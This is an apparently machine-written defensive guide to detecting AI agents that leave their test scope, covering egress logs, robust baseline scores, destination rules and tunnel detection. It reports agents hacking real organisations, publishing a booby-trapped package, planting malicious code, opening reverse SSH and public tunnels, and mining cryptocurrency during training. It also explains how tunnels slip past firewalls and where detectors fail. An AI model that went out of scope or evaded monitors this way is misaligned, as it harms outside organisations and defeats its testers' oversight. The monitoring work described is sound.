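# Detecting AI agents that leave their test scope: outbound traffic baselines, Tor and tunnel traffic, and new external accounts

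## Test scope and the records an agent leaves

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps by running commands and using tools. Developers, government institutes and specialist firms test agents before release to find out what they can do. Some tests measure hacking ability by having the agent try to break into a practice network. The test scope is the set of systems and people the testers allow the agent to interact with, and the actions they allow it to take. Anything the agent does to a system or person outside that scope is off-scope activity, whatever the reason.

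In 2026 agents left their test scope on the live internet in several tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs (a run is one attempt by one agent at one task). According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff found them after a security alert about data leaving a test machine. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had no such alert. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how staff reviewed 141,006 old runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The test records had contained evidence of these break-ins all along, but nobody had looked for it there. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

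### How testers run an agent

A model on its own only produces text. Software called a harness gives the model its task, runs the commands it writes and returns the results so that it can choose its next step. In *Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber security agency, uses "testing harness" more broadly to also include the controls, monitoring and workflows that surround the agent.

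The agent's commands run on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that testers can throw away afterwards. AISI's open-source test software, Inspect, keeps this machine separate from the harness. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect sits outside the sandbox (the isolated environment where the agent's commands run) and sends commands in. According to AISI's documentation page *Sandboxing*, the model's tool calls execute in the main evaluation process, while the shell commands those calls start run in the sandbox. The harness can therefore keep its record of the run on a machine the agent does not control.

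The agent also needs a target and an instruction. In hacking tests, the target is usually a cyber range, a simulated network built to resemble a real one, and the instruction is a written task prompt. Many prompts set a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent must break into another machine and retrieve a secret piece of data called the flag. AISI's agents had to get through three connected simulated environments to reach their flag.

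### Scope in the prompt and scope in the network

Testers can state the scope in the prompt and enforce it with network rules that refuse connections outside it. In the 2026 incidents, the network rules did not match the stated scope.

The AISI test included GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI (2026), the task prompt identified the range networks that were in scope and named several systems that were not. AISI gave the agents full internet access so that they could fetch their own tools, as a human attacker would. Nobody told them what else they could or could not do with that access. AISI intended the edge of the range to be the boundary, but no network rule enforced it.

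Anthropic's tests went wrong in the opposite way. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, and the prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag. But a misconfiguration at Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, had left the machines online, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew. When Claude came across real companies, it therefore took them for part of the exercise.

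Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in and out of scope. The AISI runs are some evidence against relying on a clearer prompt, since AISI's prompt named systems both in and out of scope, although it left open whether the agent could use the internet. ASD cautions against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards.

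Network rules are also better for detecting off-scope activity, because a rule that refuses a connection leaves a record of the refusal. If the limit exists only in the prompt, the off-scope connection goes through, and its log entry looks much like that of a permitted download.

### Open, allowlisted and closed egress

Egress is traffic that leaves the test environment, and an egress policy sets what may leave. An open policy allows all traffic out, an allowlisted policy allows traffic only to named destinations, and a closed policy allows none. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, offers all three for its sandboxes. Docker's *Policies* lists them as Open, Balanced (which blocks traffic by default but allows common development sites) and Locked Down.

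Default internet access varies between products, so it is easy to assume the wrong setting. Sandboxes from the cloud company Vercel start with unrestricted access. OpenAI's Codex command-line agent starts with none in its workspace mode, as Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, but one older setting opens the network without filtering by domain. The evaluation organisation METR runs its tests on a platform called Hawk, which on its standard infrastructure denies internet access unless a test's configuration grants it. METR warns in its documentation that this isolation is not automatically guaranteed on another provider's sandboxes, and tells users to verify it before relying on it, a check that Anthropic's tests lacked.

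The policy also affects how much work detection takes. Under a closed policy, any attempt to connect outward should be investigated. Under an allowlist, attempts to reach other sites show up as refused connections, but an agent can still use the permitted sites in ways the testers did not intend. For example, a site that supplies tools for download may also accept uploads. Under an open policy, no connections are refused, so the testers have to know what ordinary traffic looks like before they can recognise unusual traffic.

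### One upload in five records

Networks, machines and test software automatically create records, called telemetry, during a run. An example shows what the main kinds contain. Suppose an agent may download tools from a public code-hosting site, and its web traffic passes through a proxy, a relay that can forward or refuse requests. At 14:03 the agent uploads a 48-megabyte archive to an account on that site, which the testers never meant to allow.

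| Record | Entry for the invented upload |
|---|---|
| Network flow log | 10.0.4.17 (test machine) to 10.0.4.2 (proxy), port 3128; 10.0.4.2 to 203.0.113.20, port 443; about 50 MB on each leg; 14:03:07 to 14:03:30; accepted |
| DNS query log | 14:03:07, the proxy asks for the address of the code-hosting site; answer 203.0.113.20 |
| Web proxy log | 14:03:07, test machine opens an encrypted connection to the code-hosting site; allowed; 48.3 MB sent, 6 KB received |
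| Process log | 14:03:06, the shell starts `python3 send.py results.tar.gz` |
| Transcript | 14:03:05, the model writes that it will keep a copy of its results outside the machine, then calls the shell tool with the same command |

**Network flow logs** summarise connections. AWS's *Flow log records*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud service, lists the fields recorded for each one, including the source and destination addresses, the ports, the protocol, the number of packets and bytes, the start and end times, and whether the network rules accepted the traffic. An AWS sample record shows 54 packets and 8,855 bytes going to port 22 over 112 seconds. Port 22 is normally used for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, but this is only a convention, so the port number is weak evidence of what the connection carried. In the invented case, the direction and volume of the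 traffic are more informative, because 50 megabytes went out and almost nothing came back. The log does not name the file or the site, and an address may not identify the site because one address can serve many. Because the traffic went through a proxy, the test machine's own record does not give the final destination.

AWS's default format for these logs leaves out the fields that identify the virtual machine or container, so testers who run many agents side by side need a custom format or some other way to match a network interface to a run. By default, AWS also groups traffic into windows of up to ten minutes and then typically takes another five to ten minutes to deliver the log, so the upload could be a quarter of an hour old before anyone can search for it. Testers can shorten the window to one minute, though this produces more records. On Amazon's newer "Nitro" machines, the window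 is never longer than one minute.

**DNS query logs** supply the missing name. DNS is the system that turns a site's name into a numerical address, and its log records which machine requested which name, when, and what answer came back. A lookup does not prove that a connection followed or show how much data moved. Some connections produce no lookup, because machines store recent answers for a while. The table lists the proxy as the requester because the proxy does the lookups here. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, recommends that its users have the proxy resolve each destination and then check the resulting address against its rules. The drawback is that the DNS log no longer identifies the machine behind the request, so testers have to get that from the proxy.

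**Web proxy logs** link each test machine to the sites it requested and record whether the proxy allowed or refused each request. For unencrypted requests, they can also include the full page address. They miss any traffic that can leave without passing through the proxy. Docker's sandboxes send all web traffic through a proxy on the host computer. Other TCP connections need an explicit rule, and UDP and ICMP traffic cannot leave the sandbox.

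**Process logs** are recorded inside the virtual machine. They list each program that started, its command, the program that launched it, the user account and the time. Here they show the archive's name and that a script sent it, but not the destination, which is in `send.py`. Process logs don't usually keep the contents of scripts. The agent works on the same machine, sometimes with administrator rights, and might be able to alter the log, so a copy sent off the machine as each event happens is better evidence than a file found there at the end.

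**Transcripts** hold the agent's messages, its tool calls and, where the developer makes it available, its reasoning. They are the only record that bears directly on what the agent was trying to do. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a booby-trapped software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, and then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Packet counts could not have shown this reasoning. Transcripts are still incomplete, because a program can keep running after the tool call that started it has returned, and the transcript includes only the output that came back to the model.

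The other difficulty is the volume of transcripts. In a later and much wider search, reported in September 2026, Anthropic automatically scanned transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. This is a reasonable way to audit past runs, but it helps with a run in progress only if testers scan each transcript as the harness writes it.

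### What encryption hides

Most web traffic today is encrypted, including the invented upload. Encryption scrambles the content between the two ends of a connection, but the connection itself, the address at the far end, the timing and the approximate volume remain visible. The site's name is usually visible too, because the machine sends it in the opening exchange, or handshake, before the encrypted part begins. Vercel's firewall compares this name with the policy and rejects an unauthorised destination before any data moves. From the upload's traffic, the testers can establish that about 48 megabytes went to the code-hosting site, but not which account received it or what was in the archive.

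On a machine they control, testers can record more by using an inspecting proxy, which ends the agent's encrypted connection, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. The test machine will accept this only if the proxy presents a certificate, a file used to verify a site's identity, signed by an authority the machine trusts. The testers can add their own authority to the machine's trusted list. Anthropic documents a setting of this kind for Claude Code, its coding agent, intended for companies with their own certificate authority. The proxy's entry for the upload could then include the receiving account, the file name and, if the testers choose to store it, the archive.

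The account matters because the testers may not have issued it. In the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic keeps code-hosting credentials outside the sandbox, behind a proxy. If testers use the same setup, an upload under a login they didn't issue means the agent found or created the credentials itself.

An inspecting proxy stops some programs from working because they accept only the certificates they came with, and its store of readable traffic will contain passwords that need protecting. It may also affect the agent. One reason Mythos 5 gave for thinking it was in a simulation was that it did not recognise the certificate authorities behind its connections, which were genuine. An inspecting proxy puts an unfamiliar authority behind every site, so it could lead an agent to make the same mistake. A readable record seems worth that risk, but the risk is another reason not to rely on the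 agent's beliefs about its surroundings in place of a network rule.

### From records to alerts

Nobody can read all of these records as they arrive, so testers write rules that pick out entries and raise an alert. A pattern rule looks for anything already on a list, such as a program name, an address or a kind of request. Tor and tunnel traffic are two patterns that recur in the 2026 cases. Tor is a volunteer network that relays traffic through several machines to hide where it came from. A tunnel is a connection that carries other traffic inside it, often making a private machine reachable from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol used a public tunnelling service to expose a server running in its test environment. Each alert also needs a severity, a rank that determines how fast someone responds and what stops automatically.

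Pattern rules are easy to check, because whoever receives the alert can look up exactly what matched, but they miss anything that isn't on the list. An anomaly rule compares a run's outbound traffic with the egress baseline, a description of the traffic that in-scope runs of the same task normally produce, and fires when the difference is large. It can catch behaviour nobody thought to list, but it also produces more false alarms (alerts about in-scope activity), because an agent that solves a task in an unusual but permitted way looks anomalous too.

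A pattern rule that flags forbidden destinations would miss the hypothetical upload because the code-hosting site is on the allowlist. An anomaly rule on outgoing volume would easily catch it if ordinary runs send that site a few kilobytes, but might miss it if some of them upload 40 megabytes of test results. The testers can't know which is the case until they measure the traffic from ordinary runs.

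## Measuring normal outbound traffic

An egress baseline is a list of destinations and typical figures, such as how much data a run sends and how many connections it opens. Testers build it mostly by sorting and counting entries in the flow logs and proxy logs of reference runs, which are runs of the same task that someone has checked and found to be in scope.

### Sorting runs into groups

Runs belong in the same group only if testers would expect similar traffic from them, and traffic depends heavily on the task. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recorded the network traffic of 3,114 agent runs across 20 tasks of five kinds. The averages below are the paper's totals for sent and received traffic combined, divided by the number of runs.

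| Kind of task | Runs | Traffic per run | Connections per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and fixing code | 516 | 65 MB | 40 |
| Answering general questions | 1,014 | 16 MB | 88 |
| Checking scientific evidence | 853 | 10 MB | 50 |
| Operating applications | 315 | 47 MB | 219 |
| Cybersecurity misuse | 416 | 74 MB | 132 |

The average coding run moved more than six times as much data as the average evidence-checking run, over fewer connections. A single volume limit for all five kinds of run would have to be well above 74 MB, and an evidence-checking run could then move seven times its usual amount without triggering an alert.

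Normal traffic also depends on the model. On the programming benchmark *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), the median number of steps per run ranged from 33 to 166 depending on the model. The sandboxes were offline, so the benchmark has no figures for outbound traffic, but a model that takes five times as many steps has more chances to download something. The software around the model probably affects traffic too. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that different agents leave recognisable patterns in the volume and timing of their traffic, even when it is encrypted. A sensible baseline group therefore contains runs with the same task, model, agent software and limits on run length.

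Testers also need to know whether their records include traffic between the agent and its own model. Li and colleagues ran the agent program on the machine they were monitoring, and traffic to and from the model provider made up 57 to 59% of the total in the question-answering and evidence-checking runs. If the harness runs outside the sandbox, as AISI's Inspect does, the sandbox's records don't include this traffic. When the records do include it, testers should count it separately, because it can easily hide changes in the other traffic.

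### Counting bytes, destinations and connections

Testers total the bytes sent and the bytes received separately for each run. Agents often download far more than they upload, so a combined total mostly measures downloads. A run that downloads 2 GB of tools and uploads 50 MB of files has nearly the same total as one that only downloads the tools.

The count of bytes sent includes some traffic that isn't an upload. A machine downloading a large file keeps sending short confirmations that the data has arrived, and these can total several megabytes for a one-gigabyte file. Flow logs include these confirmations in the count. If testers have a proxy log that records the size of each request's content, it gives a cleaner measure because it leaves the confirmations out.

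The next step is to list every destination, with the bytes sent to it, the bytes received from it and the number of runs that contacted it. The destination names have to come from the DNS or proxy log. Testers then have to decide what counts as one destination. Large sites spread their content over many machine names, some of which change daily, so a list of full names will constantly show new entries. Grouping the names under the site's main domain fixes this, but on a code-hosting site it also merges millions of unrelated projects into one entry. The best compromise is probably to group most sites by domain, and the few that host other people's content by account or project if an inspecting proxy makes that possible.

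Finally, testers count the connections and record how long each one lasted. A jump in the number of connections may mean that the agent is probing many machines, while a connection that stays open for hours may be a tunnel, even if it carries very little data. Cloud flow logs split long connections into several records. With ten-minute windows, an hour-long connection fills at least six records, so testers must join the records with matching addresses and ports before counting connections or measuring their length.

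### Scoring a run's volume

Testers can now ask how far a run's figure is from normal. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a handbook for quality-control staff, recommend a score built from medians:

z = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

Here x is the amount the run sent, and the median is the middle value among the reference runs. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the reference runs' distances from that value, whether above or below it. The constant 0.6745 scales the score so that, for data that follow a bell curve, z is roughly the number of standard deviations from the centre. Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest flagging any value that scores above 3.5 or below -3.5.

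In an invented example, ten runs of one task send 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 13, 14, 15, 16 and 60 MB. The median is 12 MB, halfway between the fifth and sixth values. The distances from it are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 48 MB, and their median, the MAD, is 3 MB. The run that sent 60 MB scores 0.6745 × (60 − 12) / 3, or about 10.8, far above the cut-off of 3.5. With this median and MAD, a run reaches the cut-off when it sends about 27.6 MB.

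The better-known version of the score, which uses the mean and standard deviation, would have missed this run. The 60 MB run raises the mean to 16.3 MB and the standard deviation to 15.6 MB, so it scores only 2.8, below the usual limit of 3. Iglewicz and Hoaglin point out that no value in a set of ten can score above 2.85 this way, because the score divides a value's distance from the mean by the standard deviation, and an extreme value increases both. One extreme value barely changes a median, so statisticians call the median-based score robust.

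Outbound volumes often don't follow a bell curve, because most runs send a little data and a few legitimately send a lot. Iglewicz and Hoaglin warn that a rule made for bell-shaped data will flag ordinary values in skewed data like this. Taking the logarithm of each volume first usually helps. The 60 MB run in the example then scores about 4.3, which is still over the cut-off, but by less.

The formula fails if more than half of the reference runs have the same value, because the MAD is then zero. This will be common for rare events, such as uploads to one site, and on closed networks, where normal egress is zero. In these cases, testers can set the alert to trigger on any amount above the usual value.

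The same score works for the number of connections and the length of the longest one, but each additional measure adds false alarms. Five independent measures that each flag 2% of ordinary runs would together flag nearly 10% of them.

Another invented run sends 12 MB of ordinary traffic and also submits 0.2 MB of code to a real open-source project. The submission moves the run's score from 0 to about 0.04. Lowering the cut-off can't help, because every ordinary run in the example scores further from zero than that. Yet this run is more worrying than the one that sent 60 MB, which might be a harmless backup. AISI counted an agent's attempt to get malicious code into a public project as the most serious thing it found in its 2026 runs. Because volume is a poor guide to harm, catching the submission takes rules about where the data went.

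### New and rare destinations

A first-seen rule raises an alert when a run contacts a destination that no reference run contacted. It would catch even a tiny transfer to an unfamiliar site, but it would also flag some ordinary runs, such as one where an agent looks up an error message and opens an unfamiliar blog.

Before turning the rule on, testers can estimate how many false alerts it will raise. They count the destinations that exactly one reference run contacted and divide by the number of reference runs. For example, if 40 runs produced 24 such destinations, the average is 0.6 per run. Another ordinary run should contact about as many new destinations, so the rule would raise around three false alerts for every five ordinary runs. That may be tolerable for 40 runs, but probably not for thousands. Testers can reduce the number by adding permitted sites to the list in advance, or by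 alerting only when a run also sends a new site more than a few kilobytes.

A rarity rule flags destinations that only a small share of runs contacted. If all 40 runs contacted a package registry and only one contacted a file-transfer service, the service has a rarity of 1 in 40 and is worth checking. The rule needs no earlier history because testers can compare the runs in a new batch with one another. But it assumes that runs misbehave independently. In AISI's tests, one agent left public instructions that later agents found and followed. Behaviour that spreads this way makes an off-scope destination look steadily more common.

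Some evidence suggests that the identity of the remote service is a more useful signal than the shape of the traffic. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tried to detect unapproved AI agents on office computers. For comparison, they built "behavioural twins", which were the same programs connected to a non-AI service. Two rules that used only the structure of processes and connections flagged every twin. A detector that also used the identity of the remote service flagged none of them, and it found every agent in most of its runs. The test covered only 12 synthetic agents on one workstation, and finding an unknown agent is a different problem from noticing that a known agent has left its scope. But the result is still relevant because a program that downloads a library and one that contacts a stranger's server can behave identically apart from which server they contact.

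Canale and Soulis also ran into the problem of shared addresses. Their detector could identify the service behind a shared address only while the computer still had the DNS lookup cached, which was one to five minutes. Testers who store DNS and proxy logs as they arrive don't depend on that cache.

### Uploads to services needed only for downloads

First-seen and rarity rules that work by domain both miss the code submission. Every run in the batch fetches tools from the same code-hosting site, so the site is neither new nor rare. The direction of the traffic is unusual, because the agent needed the site for downloads and this run sent code to it.

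Before the first run, testers can record whether the task requires the agent to upload anything to each permitted destination, and set an alert for any upload to the others. Package registries are an obvious place to start. According to *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), the booby-trapped package from Anthropic's tests went to the Python Package Index, the public site where Python programmers download software. A test may well need to install packages from that site, but hardly any test needs to publish one there.

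The rule depends on details that connection records lack. For this reason, the protective layer for coding agents described in *AgentBouncer* (2026) forces all outbound traffic through a proxy and decides on each request separately, using its method, full web address and content. The method is the word at the start of a web request that states its type. GET normally requests data, while POST and PUT normally send it.

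The request method alone doesn't reliably separate downloads from uploads. Git, which most developers use to copy code to and from hosting sites, sends a POST request both to download a project and to upload one. A rule that flagged every POST to the code-hosting site would raise an alert each time an agent downloaded a tool with Git. The two requests use different web addresses, so a proxy that can read the addresses can distinguish them.

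Without an inspecting proxy, testers can apply the robust score to each destination separately. Suppose the invented runs normally send the code-hosting site a median of 40 KB, with a MAD of 10 KB. The run with the extra 0.2 MB sends it about 240 KB and scores 13.5. The same submission changed the whole-run score by only 0.04, but it now stands out more than the 60 MB run did. This method is weaker when tasks require uploads to the same site, because ordinary variation may be wide enough to hide a small submission. Traffic through a permitted proxy is also a problem, because the test machine's flow log shows only the proxy.

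### When the baseline no longer fits

A baseline describes only the runs used to build it, and test batches rarely stay the same for long. Testers can easily overlook a change in the token budget, which caps the number of tokens (small pieces of text) the model can process in a run. If they double the budget and the invented runs last twice as long, the traffic might double too. The runs that sent 14, 15 and 16 MB would then send 28, 30 and 32 MB, and all three would cross the old threshold of 27.6 MB even though nothing was wrong. If a new model needs fewer steps, the old threshold will be too high and can miss a large upload that should raise an alert.

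Scoring traffic per step or per hour removes only some of the effect of run length, because agents tend to install their tools early and download less later. Rebuilding the baseline from a few supervised trials is safer whenever the task, model, agent software or budget changes. Until the new baseline is ready, testers can rely on the rules about destinations and uploads, which depend much less on run length.

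When the baseline is updated from the latest runs, a person should approve each update. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a paper on spotting anomalies in security logs, warns that methods which learn from historical data are prone to "baseline normalisation" in changing networks. In a test environment, this would mean that the system comes to treat off-scope traffic as normal if that traffic continues for long enough.

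Small groups are another difficulty, and grouping runs more carefully makes them smaller. AISI's 122 runs covered seven models and two cyber ranges. If each model ran on both ranges, that makes 14 groups averaging fewer than nine runs each. GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 accounted for 78 of the runs, so the other five models averaged about nine runs each across both ranges. Groups this small are common elsewhere. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), which gave its agents access to public package registries, used ten runs per task in each condition.

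With so few runs, the median and the MAD are both rough estimates, so the cut-off has to be higher. In simulations with bell-shaped data, Iglewicz and Hoaglin found that keeping false labels to 5% required a cut-off of 4.19 with ten observations, 3.78 with twenty and 3.60 with forty. The list of destinations is even less reliable, because ten runs will not have visited every site that an ordinary run might use. Testers can get more runs by pooling the groups that seem most alike, though this makes the baseline less precise. Pooling seems worthwhile for destinations, since two models working on the same task need much the same sites, but it is riskier for volume because the number of steps varies so much between models.

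The reference runs may also include some that went off scope. In AISI's figures, nine of the ten off-scope runs came from Mythos 5, about a fifth of its 43 runs. A baseline for Mythos 5 built from that batch before the alert would have included those nine runs as normal.

The robust score still works when many of the reference runs are bad. If the runs that sent 14, 15 and 16 MB in the invented example had each sent 60 MB instead, four of the ten reference runs would be bad, and a 60 MB run would still score 7.2. If the run that sent 13 MB were also bad, the score would fall to 0.67, because the median would lie between the good and bad runs and the MAD would grow to 24.5 MB. Statisticians call this limit the breakdown point, and it is close to 50% for the median and the MAD.

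A list of destinations has no such tolerance, because a single off-scope run can add a destination that the first-seen rule will then ignore in every later run. Old records are especially risky, as Anthropic's unnoticed break-ins showed. Testers should read or scan the transcripts of reference runs before using them, and should add a destination only if they can say why the task needs it. When they find a bad run, they should remove it from the baseline but keep it on file with its cause. Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend the same for outliers generally, because the errors behind them tend to recur.

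### How well baselines work

Most of these problems are older than AI agents. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson described many of them in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper on why machine learning, though successful in other fields, was rarely used in working network intrusion detection systems. They argued that ordinary network traffic varies enormously, that every false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and that unusual traffic is not necessarily an attack. They advised researchers to aim at a narrow, well-understood target. Developers of anomaly detectors for agents still cite them. *AegisUI* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious user interfaces generated by agents, repeats their warning that detectors that look excellent on benchmarks often perform poorly in deployment.

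Test environments avoid some of the problems Sommer and Paxson described. An office network carries the traffic of hundreds of people doing different things, while a test batch repeats one task on fresh machines. Reviewers can also often explain an odd connection within minutes by reading the transcript. But test batches can provide less data for a baseline. A batch for a new model may have a dozen runs, while an office network has months of history.

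It is hard to say whether the advantages outweigh the drawbacks, because very little has been measured. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey published in July 2026, placed only one paper under network egress control and only one under comparing an agent's actions with a baseline. The latter, Agent-Sentry, learns legitimate patterns of action from past runs. It stopped 94.3% of successful prompt injections (attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads) and also stopped 4.9% of harmless runs. These results are encouraging, but Agent-Sentry works on the agent's actions rather than its network traffic, and it targets agents that an outsider has manipulated.

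Li and colleagues ran the closest test on traffic, using what they believe is the first dataset devoted to the traffic of agents running on a user's own machine. They trained 13 existing traffic-analysis methods to separate malicious runs from harmless ones. All 13 were more than 90% accurate, but a detector that never raised an alert would also have scored 90%, because 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless. Seven of the methods missed more than half of the 20 malicious runs. Four of them caught nearly all the attacks on web applications, which involve a lot of scanning and odd requests. They caught none of the runs in which the agent wrote malicious code or tried to get around a sandbox's restrictions, activity that looked like ordinary programming.

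These results don't show how well a baseline would work. The methods learned from labelled examples of bad behaviour, which testers usually lack, and those examples should have made detection easier. But Li and colleagues also hid the addresses at both ends of each connection to stop the methods from taking shortcuts, and this removed the information that first-seen and rarity rules use. The study is a reason for caution about judging runs by volume and timing, but it doesn't show whether destination rules work.

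Experts are also divided on anomaly detection. Interviewees for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have slipped out of human control, favoured it as the best available way to notice new threats. The study also reports that anomaly detection has a mixed record in cybersecurity, and that human-written signatures of known threats have historically done better. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect some agents that carry out cyberattacks to stay below the thresholds of anomaly detectors, and describe knowledge of such agents' signatures and behaviour as "almost entirely lacking". On this evidence, testers with limited time should write the rules on uploads and destinations first and add the volume score afterwards, mainly to catch large transfers that the rules don't cover.

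## Alibaba's ROME: a tunnel found by a cloud firewall

At Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, the first sign that an AI agent had left its sandbox came from an ordinary cloud firewall. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team affiliated with the company, describes the incident in two paragraphs. The team was building ROME, an open-source agent model. The incident happened during training rather than testing, but the setup was much the same. The training included reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the behaviour that earns a reward is strengthened.

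### What the developers reported

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of policy violations coming from the training servers, and the team met urgently. The firewall had detected attempts to probe or reach internal network resources, as well as traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The team first treated this as a conventional security incident and suspected misconfigured controls on outbound traffic or an intruder on the servers. But the violations kept recurring across multiple runs, with no clear pattern in their timing.

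The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with system telemetry and records of the training episodes (single attempts at a task). The odd traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The model logs for those episodes showed the agent starting the tool calls and code that led to the traffic. The task prompts hadn't asked for these actions, and the tasks didn't require them.

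In the instance the team called most striking, the agent set up and used a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside IP address. The team also observed unauthorised cryptocurrency mining on graphics processors (GPUs), which diverted computing power from training. Alibaba Cloud advises customers who get a mining alert to look for processes with heavy processor use and check network connections. Heavy processor use is normal on a training server, so the network connections were probably the better clue here.

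The alerts the team lists were for internal probing and mining traffic. The firewall may therefore never have flagged the tunnel itself, and the team may have found it only by reading the records behind those alerts.

### Where press versions differ

The story reached the press in March 2026, and several outlets added details that are not in the paper. The headline of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) implies that the agent hid what it was doing. The team wrote that the mining "quietly" diverted computing power, but described no attempt by the agent to hide it. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) adds that "ROME was stopped", but the team reported that the violations recurred and didn't mention anyone stopping a run.

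Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* says the behaviour "wasn't seen in the training stage", but the alerts came from the training servers. Live Science probably misread the team's remark that its first signal came from security telemetry, not training curves. 99Bitcoins' *Alibaba AI hijacked GPUs for crypto mining* says the researchers dismissed the alerts as a misconfiguration, but they met urgently and also considered a break-in. It also says the mining started once the tunnel was open, but the paper doesn't give the order of the two events.

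Other accounts give ROME a motive. Oramas (2026), in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, reports that ROME apparently decided more computing power and money would help it finish its tasks. Live Science describes the mining as a way to achieve a high score. The team wrote only that the events were "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use", which could mean that the agent was seeking resources or that the behaviour was a by-product of training. The team didn't report that mining earned the agent any reward.

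### How a reverse tunnel works

MITRE's public catalogue of hacking techniques, ATT&CK, has an entry called *Protocol Tunneling* (2020). It includes SSH port forwarding, which carries other data inside an encrypted SSH connection. In a reverse tunnel, the machine inside the protected network opens that connection, and people outside then use it to get in. Suppose a test machine, 10.0.4.17, sits behind a firewall that refuses all connections from the internet.

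1. The test machine opens an SSH connection to an outside server, 198.51.100.7. The firewall treats this as outbound traffic and lets it through if the egress policy allows it.
2. Over that connection, the test machine asks the server to listen on port 9000 and pass on whatever arrives there.
3. A stranger connects to port 9000 on the outside server.
4. The server sends the stranger's data back through the open SSH connection. The SSH program on the test machine unpacks the data and delivers it to another program on the same machine, or to a different machine on the internal network. Replies return by the same route.

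Firewalls generally apply inbound rules to new connections from outside, and let in replies on connections that began inside. The stranger's data arrives in such a reply, so the inbound rules never apply to it. In this example, only an outbound rule could have stopped the tunnel, at the first step.

The test machine's flow log contains a connection to 198.51.100.7 but not the stranger's address. If the stranger then reaches a second internal machine, the log records a connection to it from the test machine, which an investigator could easily mistake for the agent's work. The internal probing at Alibaba might in principle have come from someone at the far end of the tunnel, but the team attributed it to the agent and published nothing about what the tunnel carried.

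### Detecting SSH tunnels

The process log often gives the clearest evidence because it records the options in a command. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Protocol Tunneling* (2025) recommends looking for SSH programs started with -L or -R, which set up forwarding, with -R used for a reverse tunnel. It also recommends matching each program start to a network connection that follows within a set number of seconds, to link the command to a destination.

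Security companies publish rules that can help detect such tunnels. Splunk's *Windows Protocol Tunneling with Plink* covers Plink, an SSH program for Windows, including renamed copies. The rule checks for seven options, but three of them (-l, -P and -pw) only supply a user name, port and password, so they also appear in ordinary logins. Testers who adapt the rule should probably alert on the forwarding options and record these three only as context for investigators.

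The usual sign of a reverse tunnel in network records is a connection to an unfamiliar address that stays open much longer than the task needs. The ratio of bytes sent to bytes received may also be unusual. MITRE suggests setting a threshold for this ratio but leaves defenders to choose the number. If an outsider uses 200 KB of requests to fetch 50 MB of files through the tunnel, the test machine sends about 250 times as much as it receives. A machine downloading a project over SSH would receive far more than it sends.

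MITRE also recommends checking for protocols on unexpected ports. SSH is easy to recognise because each side begins with a short unencrypted line that names the protocol. A firewall that reads the start of a connection can therefore spot SSH on a port meant for web traffic, but a basic flow log can't. MITRE also suggests flagging unusually random data on standard ports, but this helps less where encrypted web traffic is normal, because all encrypted data looks random.

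Some harmless SSH traffic looks like a tunnel. Git can copy code over SSH, though those connections are usually short and go to a known site. Administrators may keep an SSH session open all day, but on a test machine their connections normally come in from the testers' side.

False alarms are harder to avoid in hacking tests, because agents use SSH tunnels as part of the exercise. An agent that has broken into one machine on a cyber range may tunnel through it to reach the next network, as a human tester would. A rule that fires on every forwarding option would interrupt this in-scope work. Requiring a destination outside the range as well would remove most of those false alarms. MITRE's strategy includes a list of permitted tunnelling tools, but for these tests a list of permitted destinations is more useful.

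### Detecting public tunnelling services

A public tunnelling service provides the outside server, so the user needs only a client program and often an account. The client connects out to the provider, which assigns a public web address and forwards traffic from that address to the client. Examples include ngrok, Cloudflare's cloudflared and the remote tunnels built into the code editor VS Code. GPT-5.6 Sol registered with tunnel providers during AISI's tests.

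The tunnel client normally has to look up the provider's name before connecting, so a DNS or proxy log should contain that name. The public address that visitors use is harder to find in these logs, because the test machine has no reason to look up its own address. It can also include random text that changes every 12 hours, according to MITRE ATT&CK's entry on ngrok (2023). The transcript is a better place to look for the public address, because client programs usually print it.

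Process logs can identify the client program. Elastic's rule *Potential Protocol Tunneling via Cloudflared* fires when a program starts with "tunnel" among its arguments and matches Cloudflare's client by file name, original file name or digital signature. Because it checks the original name and the signature, the rule still works on a renamed copy. This version applies only to Windows, so testers whose agents work on Linux would need an equivalent.

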